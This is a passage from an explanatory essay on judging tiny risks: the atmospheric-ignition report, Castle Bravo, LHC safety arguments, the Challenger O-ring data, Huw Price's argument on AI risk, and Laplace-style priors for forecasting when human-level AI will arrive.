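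A different reaction, which turns nitrogen into carbon and oxygen, would need a ball only about 7 metres in radius, which a few tonnes of perfectly efficient fuel could heat. But this reaction releases less energy, so its safety factor is higher. In a large enough fireball, the escaping radiation would also collide with hot electrons and carry off more energy.

This argument is much stronger than the inference from the French experiment, because it covers every temperature, including those of a hotter bomb, and its deliberate exaggerations leave room for error. But Konopinski, Marvin and Teller conclude only that no self-propagating reaction is "likely" in their report's abstract, which appears in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. At the end of the report, they leave open the distant possibility of "some other less simple mode of burning". They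 call further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Later work mostly supported them. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found by experiment that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than the report had assumed. One of the physicists, Alexander Zucker, recalled that for security reasons nobody told the team directly why these data were of interest. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that igniting the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater contains. It would also require a 20-million-megaton explosion, whereas the largest bomb ever tested released 50 megatons.

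The report's list of nuclear reactions in air was careful, but it left one out, as Wiescher and Langanke point out. Neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn some of the nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction could not ignite anything, but by the 1960s weapons tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere worldwide.

A safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of two amounts of energy, and it doesn't measure how likely the calculation is to be wrong. Inside Science credits a 1959 feature by the novelist Pearl Buck with keeping the fear of ignition alive. The feature, based on an interview with the physicist Arthur Compton, reported that he would accept a risk of ignition of up to about three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. The 1946 report contains no such figure.

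### Castle Bravo

Weapons designers made a much worse forecast about an actual bomb. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive (2006), the designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* records that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, reaching islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One of the fishermen died.

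If the designers meant 4 to 8 megatons as a 90% range, with probabilities that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they were giving a yield of 15 megatons or more a chance of about one in 500,000. An error in their model is a far more likely explanation than such bad luck.

The usual explanation involves lithium-7, the more common form of lithium, which was part of the bomb's fuel. The designers had supposedly overlooked that fast neutrons turn it into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on how safety arguments go wrong, repeats this account as its example of a model that was too narrow.

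The lithium-7 explanation is false. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that in modern Los Alamos calculations lithium-7 contributes little to the yield. Colleagues at Livermore got similar results with their own codes. The story was plausible because estimates of how readily lithium-7 produces tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the original calculations had other faults, perhaps in how they described materials under extreme conditions, but say the real reason may never be fully understood.

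Ord and his colleagues' general point still holds, because the forecast failed whatever the cause. But not knowing the cause makes the case more worrying, because nobody can be sure that they fixed the right thing. If the designers had merely left out one reaction, they could have added it and trusted the next forecast more.

The two calculations also had different purposes. To rule out igniting the air, physicists only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, so they could exaggerate the danger at every step. The designers of Bravo wanted a best estimate of the yield, which could be too high or too low. They could still have planned the evacuation around a much larger explosion.

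### Looking for a precedent in nature

Bethe had a simpler reason to think that the air would not ignite. He pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the centres of ordinary stars, at about 20 million degrees, are much hotter than the material around an atomic bomb. Nuclear reactions in that material would therefore be less frequent than in stars, which were a useful precedent for a situation that seemed to have none on Earth.

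Physicists used the same approach for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a machine near Geneva that collides protons at very high energies. Some people feared that it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei into more strangelets, or about a change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light.

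The main reply is that such collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit the atmosphere. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimates how often they do so with at least the energy of an LHC collision. A cosmic ray strikes a nucleus that is nearly at rest, so it needs about 10^17 electronvolts to match two LHC beams meeting head-on. About 5 × 10^-14 rays with at least that energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^18 square centimetres, so it receives about 250,000 such hits a second, or more than 3 × 10^22 since the planet formed.

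Each of the LHC's two largest detectors was expected to record about 10^17 collisions in its lifetime. By this count, the Earth has already had the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun, with 10,000 times the surface area, has had about a billion, and all the stars in the visible universe together have had about 10^31.

Ellis and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the comparison. Whatever a cosmic ray produces keeps moving at enormous speed and might fly straight through the Earth, while a particle produced by two beams meeting head-on could be slow enough to stay. Charged objects lose energy as they pass through matter, so an electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth either way, but a neutral one might not.

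The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this gap in 2008 by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. If such black holes grew quickly, they would have destroyed these stars long before the stars reached their observed ages. Black holes that grew slowly enough to spare the stars would take billions of years to harm the Earth.

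The legal scholar Eric Johnson, in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), is more critical. He notes that an official safety report in 2003 relied on black holes evaporating, which physicists widely expect but have never observed, and that the 2008 review put more weight on astronomy. Giddings and Mangano conceded that they could not guarantee that the Earth would trap black holes from cosmic rays in every scenario. Ellis and colleagues nevertheless used the Earth's survival as reassurance and concluded that there was "no conceivable danger".

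People who change their main argument but keep their conclusion may be looking for support for something they have already decided. Four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 review worked at CERN, which was building the collider. That is a reason for outsiders to check the work, though the argument from dense stars does seem to improve on relying on evaporation alone.

### Observers exist only where nothing went wrong

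A more unusual objection to the cosmic-ray argument is that nobody would survive to observe the destruction of their own planet. Suppose collisions destroyed 999 of every 1,000 inhabited planets. Everyone still alive would be on one of the remaining planets and would look back on billions of quiet years, just as people in a safe universe would. So the Earth's survival is not evidence that the universe is safe in the way that a series of clicks is evidence that a revolver is empty.

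One reply is to look at places that observers do not depend on. We could exist even if cosmic rays had destroyed many distant white dwarfs, but we would then see fewer old ones. Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza and colleagues used similar evidence in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a 1999 safety study for an earlier collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. They pointed to the Moon, whose surface cosmic rays have hit for billions of years, and to interstellar space, where new stars would sweep up any strangelets as they formed.

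That reply does not work for a disaster that spreads at the speed of light, because nobody would see it coming or survive to observe its effects. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom (2005) instead used the date at which the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, almost all observers would live early in the history of the universe, before one reached them. Suppose a disaster strikes any given region once every 100 million years on average, and some planets form 2 billion years later than others. The chance that a region survives those extra 2 billion years is e^-20, or about one in 500 million, so almost no observers would live on the later planets. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that disasters of this kind are rare.

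Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year. According to Ord and colleagues, the Brookhaven collider had by then been running for five years on a safety case with this flaw. The correction also relies on a model of when planets form, which could be wrong. But the corrected estimate of the risk was still very low, which shows that an argument can have a serious flaw even when its conclusion is right.

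### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the argument is sound. A disaster must happen either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Writing "given" as a vertical bar, P(X and A) is P(X|A)P(A), and the other term works the same way. This gives:

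P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in ten thousand chance of disaster if it is. The first term is 0.000000001 × 0.999, or almost exactly one in a billion. The second is 0.0001 × 0.001, or one in ten million. The total is about 1.01 in ten million, roughly a hundred times the figure in the report, and 99% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

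Refining the original calculation would hardly help. If physicists lowered their figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would fall only from 1.01 to 1.00 in ten million. The other two inputs matter much more, as these examples show for a calculated risk of one in a billion:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
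|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 million |

Allowing for model error raises the estimate here only because the calculated risk is so small that almost any alternative is higher. If the calculated risk of disaster were 99.9999%, the same formula would lower the estimate. If it were 10%, a one in a thousand chance of a flaw would hardly change the estimate.

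### Where the two inputs could come from

Ord and colleagues begin estimating the chance that an argument is flawed by looking at how often scientific papers are retracted. In a large biomedical database, Cokol and colleagues (2007) found about 6 retractions per 100,000 papers. They estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 per 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flawed papers is probably higher.

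Another way to estimate the chance that an argument contains an error is to count its steps. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2% of drug administrations, although lives depend on it. Ord and colleagues assume that physicists are more careful, but probably not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest an error rate of about one in a thousand per simple calculation. A study that put the Brookhaven collider's strangelet risk below two in a billion per year needed around 30 steps. If each step had only a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the whole argument would still have a 0.3% chance of containing one.

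These figures have the usual weakness of base rates. A biomedical paper is not very similar to a physics argument that many critics have attacked, and a hospital ward is even less like either. But the formula does not need precise inputs. Anyone who relies on a figure of one in a billion has to believe that the chance of a serious flaw in the argument is extremely small, and the record of science offers little support for that.

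The chance of disaster given a flawed argument is harder to estimate, and it depends on the kind of flaw. Most errors, such as a wrong digit that barely changes the result, are harmless. Suppose 99% of flaws leave the risk at one in a billion, and the other 1% are failures of basic theory that leave it at one in a hundred. The average risk is then about one in ten thousand, the figure in the worked example. Nearly all of that risk comes from the rare failures of theory, for which there is no good record.

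Ord and colleagues think we have very little idea how likely the LHC would be to cause a disaster if the argument for its safety were flawed. They take 1,000 expected deaths as an illustrative limit on acceptable risk. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a flaw is one in ten thousand, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They say it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantial argument, and conclude that the LHC's safety report should not have settled whether the collider was safe.

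That conclusion seems too strong. A figure above 0.15% needs reasons as much as a figure below it does, just as 50% was no more neutral than 1% in the dispute about AI. Even if one safety argument fails, a speculative particle would endanger the Earth only if some mechanism made it, kept it stable and let it grow. The worked example's figure of one in ten million implies about 650 expected deaths, which is under the limit.

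It is also hard to decide how seriously to take far-fetched mechanisms. Sandberg uses the example of someone summoning an army of demons. A sceptic might give this a negligible probability. But if the sceptic moves 1% of the way towards the view of people who are sure that demons are a threat, the probability becomes about 1%, which is far too high to ignore. So the prior depends heavily on how much weight a forecaster gives to other people's beliefs, and there is no agreed rule for choosing that weight.

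Separate arguments are more useful, because a disaster then requires all of them to fail. Physicists give three arguments that black holes made by the collider would be harmless. First, they would evaporate. Second, any that lasted would keep an electric charge, so similar ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, which has survived. Third, even if they were neutral, dense stars would have stopped the ones made by cosmic rays, and those stars have survived too. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would fail together one time in a million.

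The safety arguments are not independent, though here the connection between them helps. Black holes would evaporate and lose their charge through closely related physical processes. If physicists were wrong about evaporation, black holes would probably keep their charge too, and the Earth's survival would then be good evidence of safety. In other cases, arguments can share a faulty assumption and fail together, so having three of them is much less reassuring.

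The LHC has run at high energy since 2010 without harming the Earth, but this is almost no evidence of which estimate was better. A forecaster who gave disaster a one in ten million chance and one who gave it a one in a billion chance both expected to survive, and their logarithmic scores differ by only about 0.0000001. People have to judge such estimates by examining the arguments behind them. Ord and colleagues recommend having a separate group redo the calculations, as Livermore eventually did for Bravo, and giving a team of critics the job of arguing that the danger is real. They also suggest testing a model against smaller, more common accidents if it predicts any. Engineers had this kind of evidence before the Challenger launch in 1986.

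## The Challenger launch: extrapolating below the tested temperature

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching because the seals in the joints would be colder than on any earlier flight. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

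### The evidence on the eve of the launch

Each booster was a stack of steel segments with three "field joints", which workers assembled at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. When the booster ignited, the pressure opened a small gap in the joint within about 0.6 seconds, and the O-rings had to spring back into shape fast enough to fill it. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared using a cold, hard O-ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that a compressed O-ring at 75°F (24°C) is five times more responsive in returning to its shape than one at 30°F (−1°C).

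The shuttle had flown 24 times, never with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C). The forecast for launch morning was about 31°F, just below freezing. That was 22 degrees below the coldest flight, while the earlier flights spanned a range of 28 degrees.

NASA's managers had some evidence for launching. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, told the Presidential Commission about two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test device rather than a real joint. Thiokol had also found that an O-ring could seal with 0.125 inches cut out of it, more than twice the deepest erosion on any field joint that had flown. But the coldest test of a whole motor that Mulloy knew of was at 40°F.

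### The flights that nobody plotted

Hot gas had damaged field-joint O-rings on seven earlier flights, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest flight had three damaged O-rings, the warmest had two, and the others had one each. People on the teleconference that night looked at these seven flights and saw no clear relation between damage and temperature. In *Challenger*, a teaching note on the episode, Cherry wonders whether they would have seen a relation if the warmest flight had damaged only one O-ring.

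Comparing damaged flights with each other can reveal whether cold makes damage worse, but not whether it makes damage more likely. For that, they also needed the flights without damage, which the Presidential Commission added:

| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about one in 300. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the cutoff for the coldest flights came from looking at the data.

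The damage may also have been partly due to NASA raising the pressure it used to check the joints for leaks, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings. Damage became more common after the change, rising from one of nine flights to six of fifteen. Those fifteen included all four cold flights, which all had damage, and eleven warmer flights, of which only two did. So the leak check may have contributed, but it doesn't account for the effect of temperature.

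Edward Tufte, an expert on statistical graphics, has argued that a single plot of damage against temperature would have stopped the launch, and he blamed the engineers for not drawing it. The Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation* replies that the engineers had tried to get the temperatures of the earlier launches and did not have them. The engineers also had a reasonable answer to the objection that a 75°F flight had leaked too. A little light grey soot had passed the first O-ring on that flight, while on the 53°F flight the grease behind the ring was jet black over a much longer stretch.

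Tufte's charge seems unfair to people who had a few hours to prepare, but it is fairer to NASA and Thiokol as organisations, which had a year after the 53°F flight to analyse the record and did not.

### Estimating the risk at 31°F

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published the analysis that was missing. They used the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered, and fitted a logistic regression. Let p be the chance that a given field joint's primary O-ring (the first of the two) is damaged, and t its temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The fitted equation is:

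log(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds. Fitting a straight line to the log odds keeps the probability between 0% and 100%, whereas a line fitted to p itself would eventually leave that range. Each degree of cooling multiplies the odds of damage by about 1.12, so the 22 degrees between 53°F and 31°F multiply them by nearly 13.

The uncertainty grows with distance from the middle of the data, which for this purpose is about 64°F. A standard approximation gives these ranges:

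| Temperature | Estimated chance of damage to each O-ring | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 70°F | 5% | 2% to 10% |
| 60°F | 14% | 7% to 26% |
| 53°F | 26% | 9% to 56% |
| 31°F | 82% | 16% to 99% |

The best estimate was that about five of the six primary O-rings would be damaged at 31°F, but the data alone could not rule out damage to only one.

Damage to an O-ring would not necessarily cause a disaster, because an eroded O-ring could still seal, and there was a backup. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure as at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. The 13% implies that a joint with a damaged primary O-ring had roughly a 3% chance of failing completely. The flight record offers little direct support for that 3%, since NASA had found no erosion on the backup O-ring in any of 171 field joints. But cold would slow the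 backup O-ring too, which is a reason to treat 13% as a minimum.

### Doubts about the estimate

The result depends on how one counts the damage. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* fits the same kind of equation to the records in two textbooks, and estimates the chance of damage per O-ring at 31°F as 82% from one textbook's records and 99% from the other's.

A bigger doubt is whether the equation holds below 53°F. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call the step down to 31°F an "enormous extrapolation" and propose a different model for it. A curve in which the risk of damage rises as the temperature falls to 53°F and then levels off at 26% would fit the earlier flights just as well. With the other assumptions unchanged, it would lower the chance of catastrophe from 13% to about 4%. Like other ordinary error bars, the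 95% intervals in the table don't allow for the possibility that the equation fails below 53°F.

Statisticians often search for the model that best fits their data and then treat it as if they knew it was correct, which tends to make their ranges too narrow. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, uses the shuttle as one of two examples of this problem. The other is a Stanford University group that used ten economic models in 1980 to forecast oil prices. Under the group's main scenario, the models' average forecast for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, with a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. One of the other scenarios had come fairly close, but the group's final report concentrated on the main one.

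The physical behaviour of the O-rings helps to choose between the curves. Rubber springs back more slowly as it gets colder, and there is no apparent reason for this trend to stop at 53°F. In experiments after the accident, O-rings in a tightly fitting joint sealed consistently at 55°F, only marginally at 40 to 50°F, and not at all at 25°F. A curve that levels off therefore looks unlikely, though the experiments used small test devices and came too late to inform the launch decision.

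Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley also had the benefit of hindsight. They left the accident out of their data, but they knew from it which part to study and which variable to put in the equation.

### Who had to prove what

Normally, contractors had to satisfy NASA that their equipment was ready to fly before a launch. That evening Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. Mulloy rejected the reasoning. George Hardy, another NASA manager, said he was appalled but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concerns, he said he couldn't.

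Thiokol's team then left the call for about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. A senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its recommendation. Lund told the Presidential Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He said he realised only days later that this was the opposite of the usual arrangement.

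No one could have proved that the seals would fail in such cold. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of Challenger's six joints had not failed. A prediction that every seal would fail would have been wrong about those five.

How likely the launch was to fail and who had to prove their case are separate questions. On the 13% estimate, the launch would probably succeed, so an engineer could oppose it without expecting a disaster. Reversing the burden of proof left that probability unchanged but changed the decision, because the evidence was too thin to prove the launch either safe or dangerous, and whichever side had to prove its case would lose.

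We can avoid this problem by comparing how bad each outcome would be. Suppose that losing the shuttle and its crew would be 1,000 times as bad as waiting for warmer weather. Waiting is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of that loss by more than 0.1 percentage points. On the main estimate, waiting for 60°F would have lowered the risk by 11 points. If the risk levelled off below 53°F, waiting would still have lowered it by about 2 points. Statisticians can reasonably disagree about which curve is right, but on these assumptions delaying is better under both.

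Mulloy objected, fairly, that NASA had no minimum launch temperature for the joints and that Thiokol was proposing one the night before a launch. He feared that the engineers' limit of 53°F might ground the shuttle until April. The limit was also based on the temperature during one earlier flight rather than on a test of where the O-rings stopped working. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, could see why NASA questioned 53°F, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F.

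Staying within past experience can't be an absolute rule either, since it would have forbidden the first shuttle flight. The rule is more reasonable when people can extend their experience safely, for instance by firing a chilled motor on the ground.

Mulloy also appealed to the 24 successful launches, but they were weak evidence of safety. In an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman wrote that the NASA engineers he surveyed put the risk of catastrophic failure at about 1 in 100 launches, while managers said they aimed for 1 in 100,000. If the risk was 1 in 100, there was still a 79% chance of 24 successes in a row, so the record was little help in judging which figure was closer to the truth.

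Those flights were also less reassuring than their total number, because hot gas had damaged the O-rings on some of them. The designers had expected the gas never to touch the O-rings, so the damage was a sign that they had misunderstood the joint. But managers treated each safe return as evidence that the damage was acceptable, which Feynman likened to Russian roulette.

### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, uses Challenger to illustrate the principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This follows from the same comparison of losses. If a precaution means losing C and would prevent a loss of H, it is worth taking when the probability of the larger loss is above C/H, so if H is ten times larger, the threshold is ten times lower.

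Institutions already tolerate some kinds of error more than others. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who notes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and focus on the harms AI was already causing. He objects that *Nature* dismissed leading researchers, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, without the expertise needed to be so sure that they were wrong. He does not claim that the warnings are correct.

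Price admits that the comparison with Challenger is imperfect. Boisjoly and his colleagues were warning about a system they had designed and a launch the next morning, whereas the AI researchers were worried about machines that nobody had built. NASA also had procedures for assessing warnings, though they failed, while AI had no comparable institutions. Price thinks this puts more responsibility on bodies such as scientific journals. The biggest difference is the number of lives at stake, which was seven for Challenger and would be eight billion for AI.

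He suggests using commercial aviation as a guide to acceptable risk, and estimates that it has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper limit for a technology that could threaten the species. With eight billion people alive, it implies 800 expected deaths, close to the limit of 1,000 that Ord and his colleagues used when discussing the Large Hadron Collider.

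One objection is that the Challenger engineers had objective probabilities and AI researchers don't. Price replies that the difference is one of degree, since the engineers had no large trials and risk managers often have to work with rough judgements. That is true, but the difference still matters because Thiokol's engineers had two dozen flights and a mechanism they could test in a laboratory.

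Another objection is that the principle would forbid almost anything. Price imagines NASA asking, "When do you want us to launch – never?" Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so great that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. If the probability needed to justify a precaution keeps falling as the claimed harm grows, anyone can meet the requirement by claiming a greater harm.

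He calls this a reasonable point and gives two replies. In practice, people have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the concern, which excludes the mugger. The problem also doesn't arise for AI at present, because researchers claim probabilities of disaster that are "very far from tiny".

The second reply answers people who compare a 5% risk of extinction to a mugger's threat, but it doesn't justify the aviation standard. If AI developers had to show that the risk was below one in 10 million, they would almost certainly fail, because the chance of a serious flaw in their safety argument would be far higher than that. Making the standard a condition for going ahead could block AI and many other new technologies, including some that are safe.

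The principle is much easier to defend as a rule about which warnings to investigate. C/H is tiny for an investigation, so a modest probability is enough to justify one. C is far larger for halting a technology, and includes any harm the technology would have prevented, so halting needs a higher probability. Price mostly uses the principle to decide what to investigate, since he advises studying AI's long-term risks alongside the immediate ones.

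## The arrival of human-level AI: a probability for something that has never happened

Unlike Thiokol's engineers, who had seven damaged flights to study, people forecasting when human-level AI will arrive have only a list of years in which it didn't. Dividing successes by attempts gives a probability of zero, which can't be right for something that many capable people are trying to build.

In 2021 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined someone who had been in isolation since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. This person had heard only how much effort people were putting into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet. Davidson asked what probability the person should give in 2021, from that record alone, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

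### Laplace's rule of succession

The traditional answer comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. For AGI, we can treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p. Laplace assumed that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the first trial.

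For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaging this over all the values of p gives the chance of n failures for someone who doesn't know p:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same formula, the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by the chance of n failures gives the chance that the next trial also fails, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that it succeeds is the remainder:

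P(success on the next trial) = 1/(n + 2)

The same division works for m more trials. They all fail with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so:

P(at least one success in m more trials) = m/(n + m + 1)

AGI did not arrive in the 65 years from 1956 to 2020. The chance that it arrives in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is therefore 16/82, or about 20%. The chance for 2021 alone is 1/67, and keeping it fixed for 16 years would give 21%. The correct figure is a little lower because each further year without AGI should reduce the estimate for the next, as *A toy model for technological existential risk* explains for a similar calculation.

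### Why the rule misfires

With no failures yet, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/2 chance of success in the first year. Someone using it in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. Davidson returned to this problem in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, where he applies the rule to the Gherkin, a London skyscraper finished in 2003, and gets a 50% chance that it collapses in its first year.

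Laplace's rule ignores what people know in advance, such as that new buildings rarely fall down and that ambitious research rarely succeeds in a year. Decades of failure only partly correct for this, so its 20% estimate is still too high.

The fault is treating every value of p as equally likely, which again applies the principle of indifference. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that this makes a value between 0 and 0.0001 no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes rarely succeed.

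The answer also depends on the length of a trial. With two-year trials, the chance of AGI in the first ten years is 83%, and with monthly trials it is 99%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) illustrate the problem in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* with two seismologists whose region has had no earthquakes for a decade. One counts the decade as a single trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten one-year trials and gets 48%.

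Their repair is to make the trials ever shorter. Suppose an event hasn't happened in T years, and we want its chance in the next t years. If each year contains k trials, Laplace's rule gives kt/(kT + kt + 1). As k grows, the 1 stops mattering, which leaves:

P(at least one event in the next t years) = t/(T + t)

The repair removes the dependence on units, so both seismologists now get 50%. But the estimate for AGI is still optimistic, at 16/81, or about 20%. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their formula performs poorly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and people have not been watching for long.

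With enough data, the starting assumption matters less. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance that Chile will have another earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before 2030. Their method gives 62% when applied to only the last three such earthquakes, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. With records back to 1906, their method gives 56%, and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 60%. If an event has never happened, the starting assumption matters less only after a very long wait. Davidson thinks Laplace's rule may be acceptable for estimating how long Christianity will last, since its 2,000-year history is his main reason to expect it to continue. AI research had lasted only 65 years, so the starting assumption still matters when forecasting human-level AI.

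### Davidson's four inputs

Open Philanthropy has since changed its name, and Davidson's report is now Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. It keeps Laplace's structure but lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial, which Laplace's rule sets at 50%.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimate.
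- The start date is when failures begin to count.
- The trial definition is what counts as one attempt, such as a year of research.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). Setting N to 2 and v to 1 gives Laplace's rule.

More virtual successes mean more confidence in the first-trial probability. Suppose someone starts at 1/100 and then sees 50 failures. With 0.1 virtual successes the estimate falls to 1/600, and with 10 it falls only to 1/105. Davidson finds the first change much too large and the second much too small. He mostly uses one virtual success, which gives 1/150 in this example.

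With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N and n failures so far, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(N + n + m − 1). If each year counts as a trial and the first-trial probability is 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/380, or 4.2%. The 65 years without AGI have little effect on this figure, since they lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/365. On these assumptions, the chance of no AGI by the end of 2020 was 82%, so its absence is unsurprising.

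The first-trial probability matters much more. A value of 1/100 gives an 8.9% chance by 2036, while 1/1,000 gives 1.5%. To choose a value, Davidson looked at four reference classes, and he considers the most informative to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because that list leaves out the failures, he lowers the estimate to a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300.

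Mathematics has better data but seems less relevant. Notable unsolved conjectures had roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. His count of inventions that transformed work and society suggested a figure below 1 in 130. He also considered how many transformative technologies all the fields now pursuing them could plausibly produce. He settled on a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best guess, and called all of these arguments fairly weak.

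Forecasters also risk counting the same failures twice. Anyone choosing the first-trial probability in 2021 knew that AGI hadn't arrived, and may have picked a lower number for that reason before applying the formula.

Moving the start date back to 5000 BC lowers the estimate only from 4.2% to about 3% when Davidson weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress. Someone could argue for that date on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since then. With these weights, the whole period before 1956 counts as only 139 to 220 modern years. Counting every year equally would lower the estimate to 0.2%, but a year in the Bronze Age contained very little technological progress.

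AGI might also be impossible. If a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that it is, the failures so far should raise that probability, and raise it most for someone who expected quick success. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the probability that AGI is impossible rises to 23%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.2%. With Laplace's first-trial probability of 50%, the probability that AGI is impossible rises to 94%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to about 1%. Laplace's 20% forecast therefore depends on being certain that AGI is possible.

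### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. He assumes that research fields typically grow by 4.3% a year and that AI has grown by about 11%, judging from the number of published papers. Each calendar year of AI research then contains as many trials as about two and a half years in a typical field. The 65 failed years become roughly 160 typical years, and the 16 years to the end of 2036 become about 40. Keeping 1/300 as the chance of success in the first typical year gives a probability of 40/499, or 8%.

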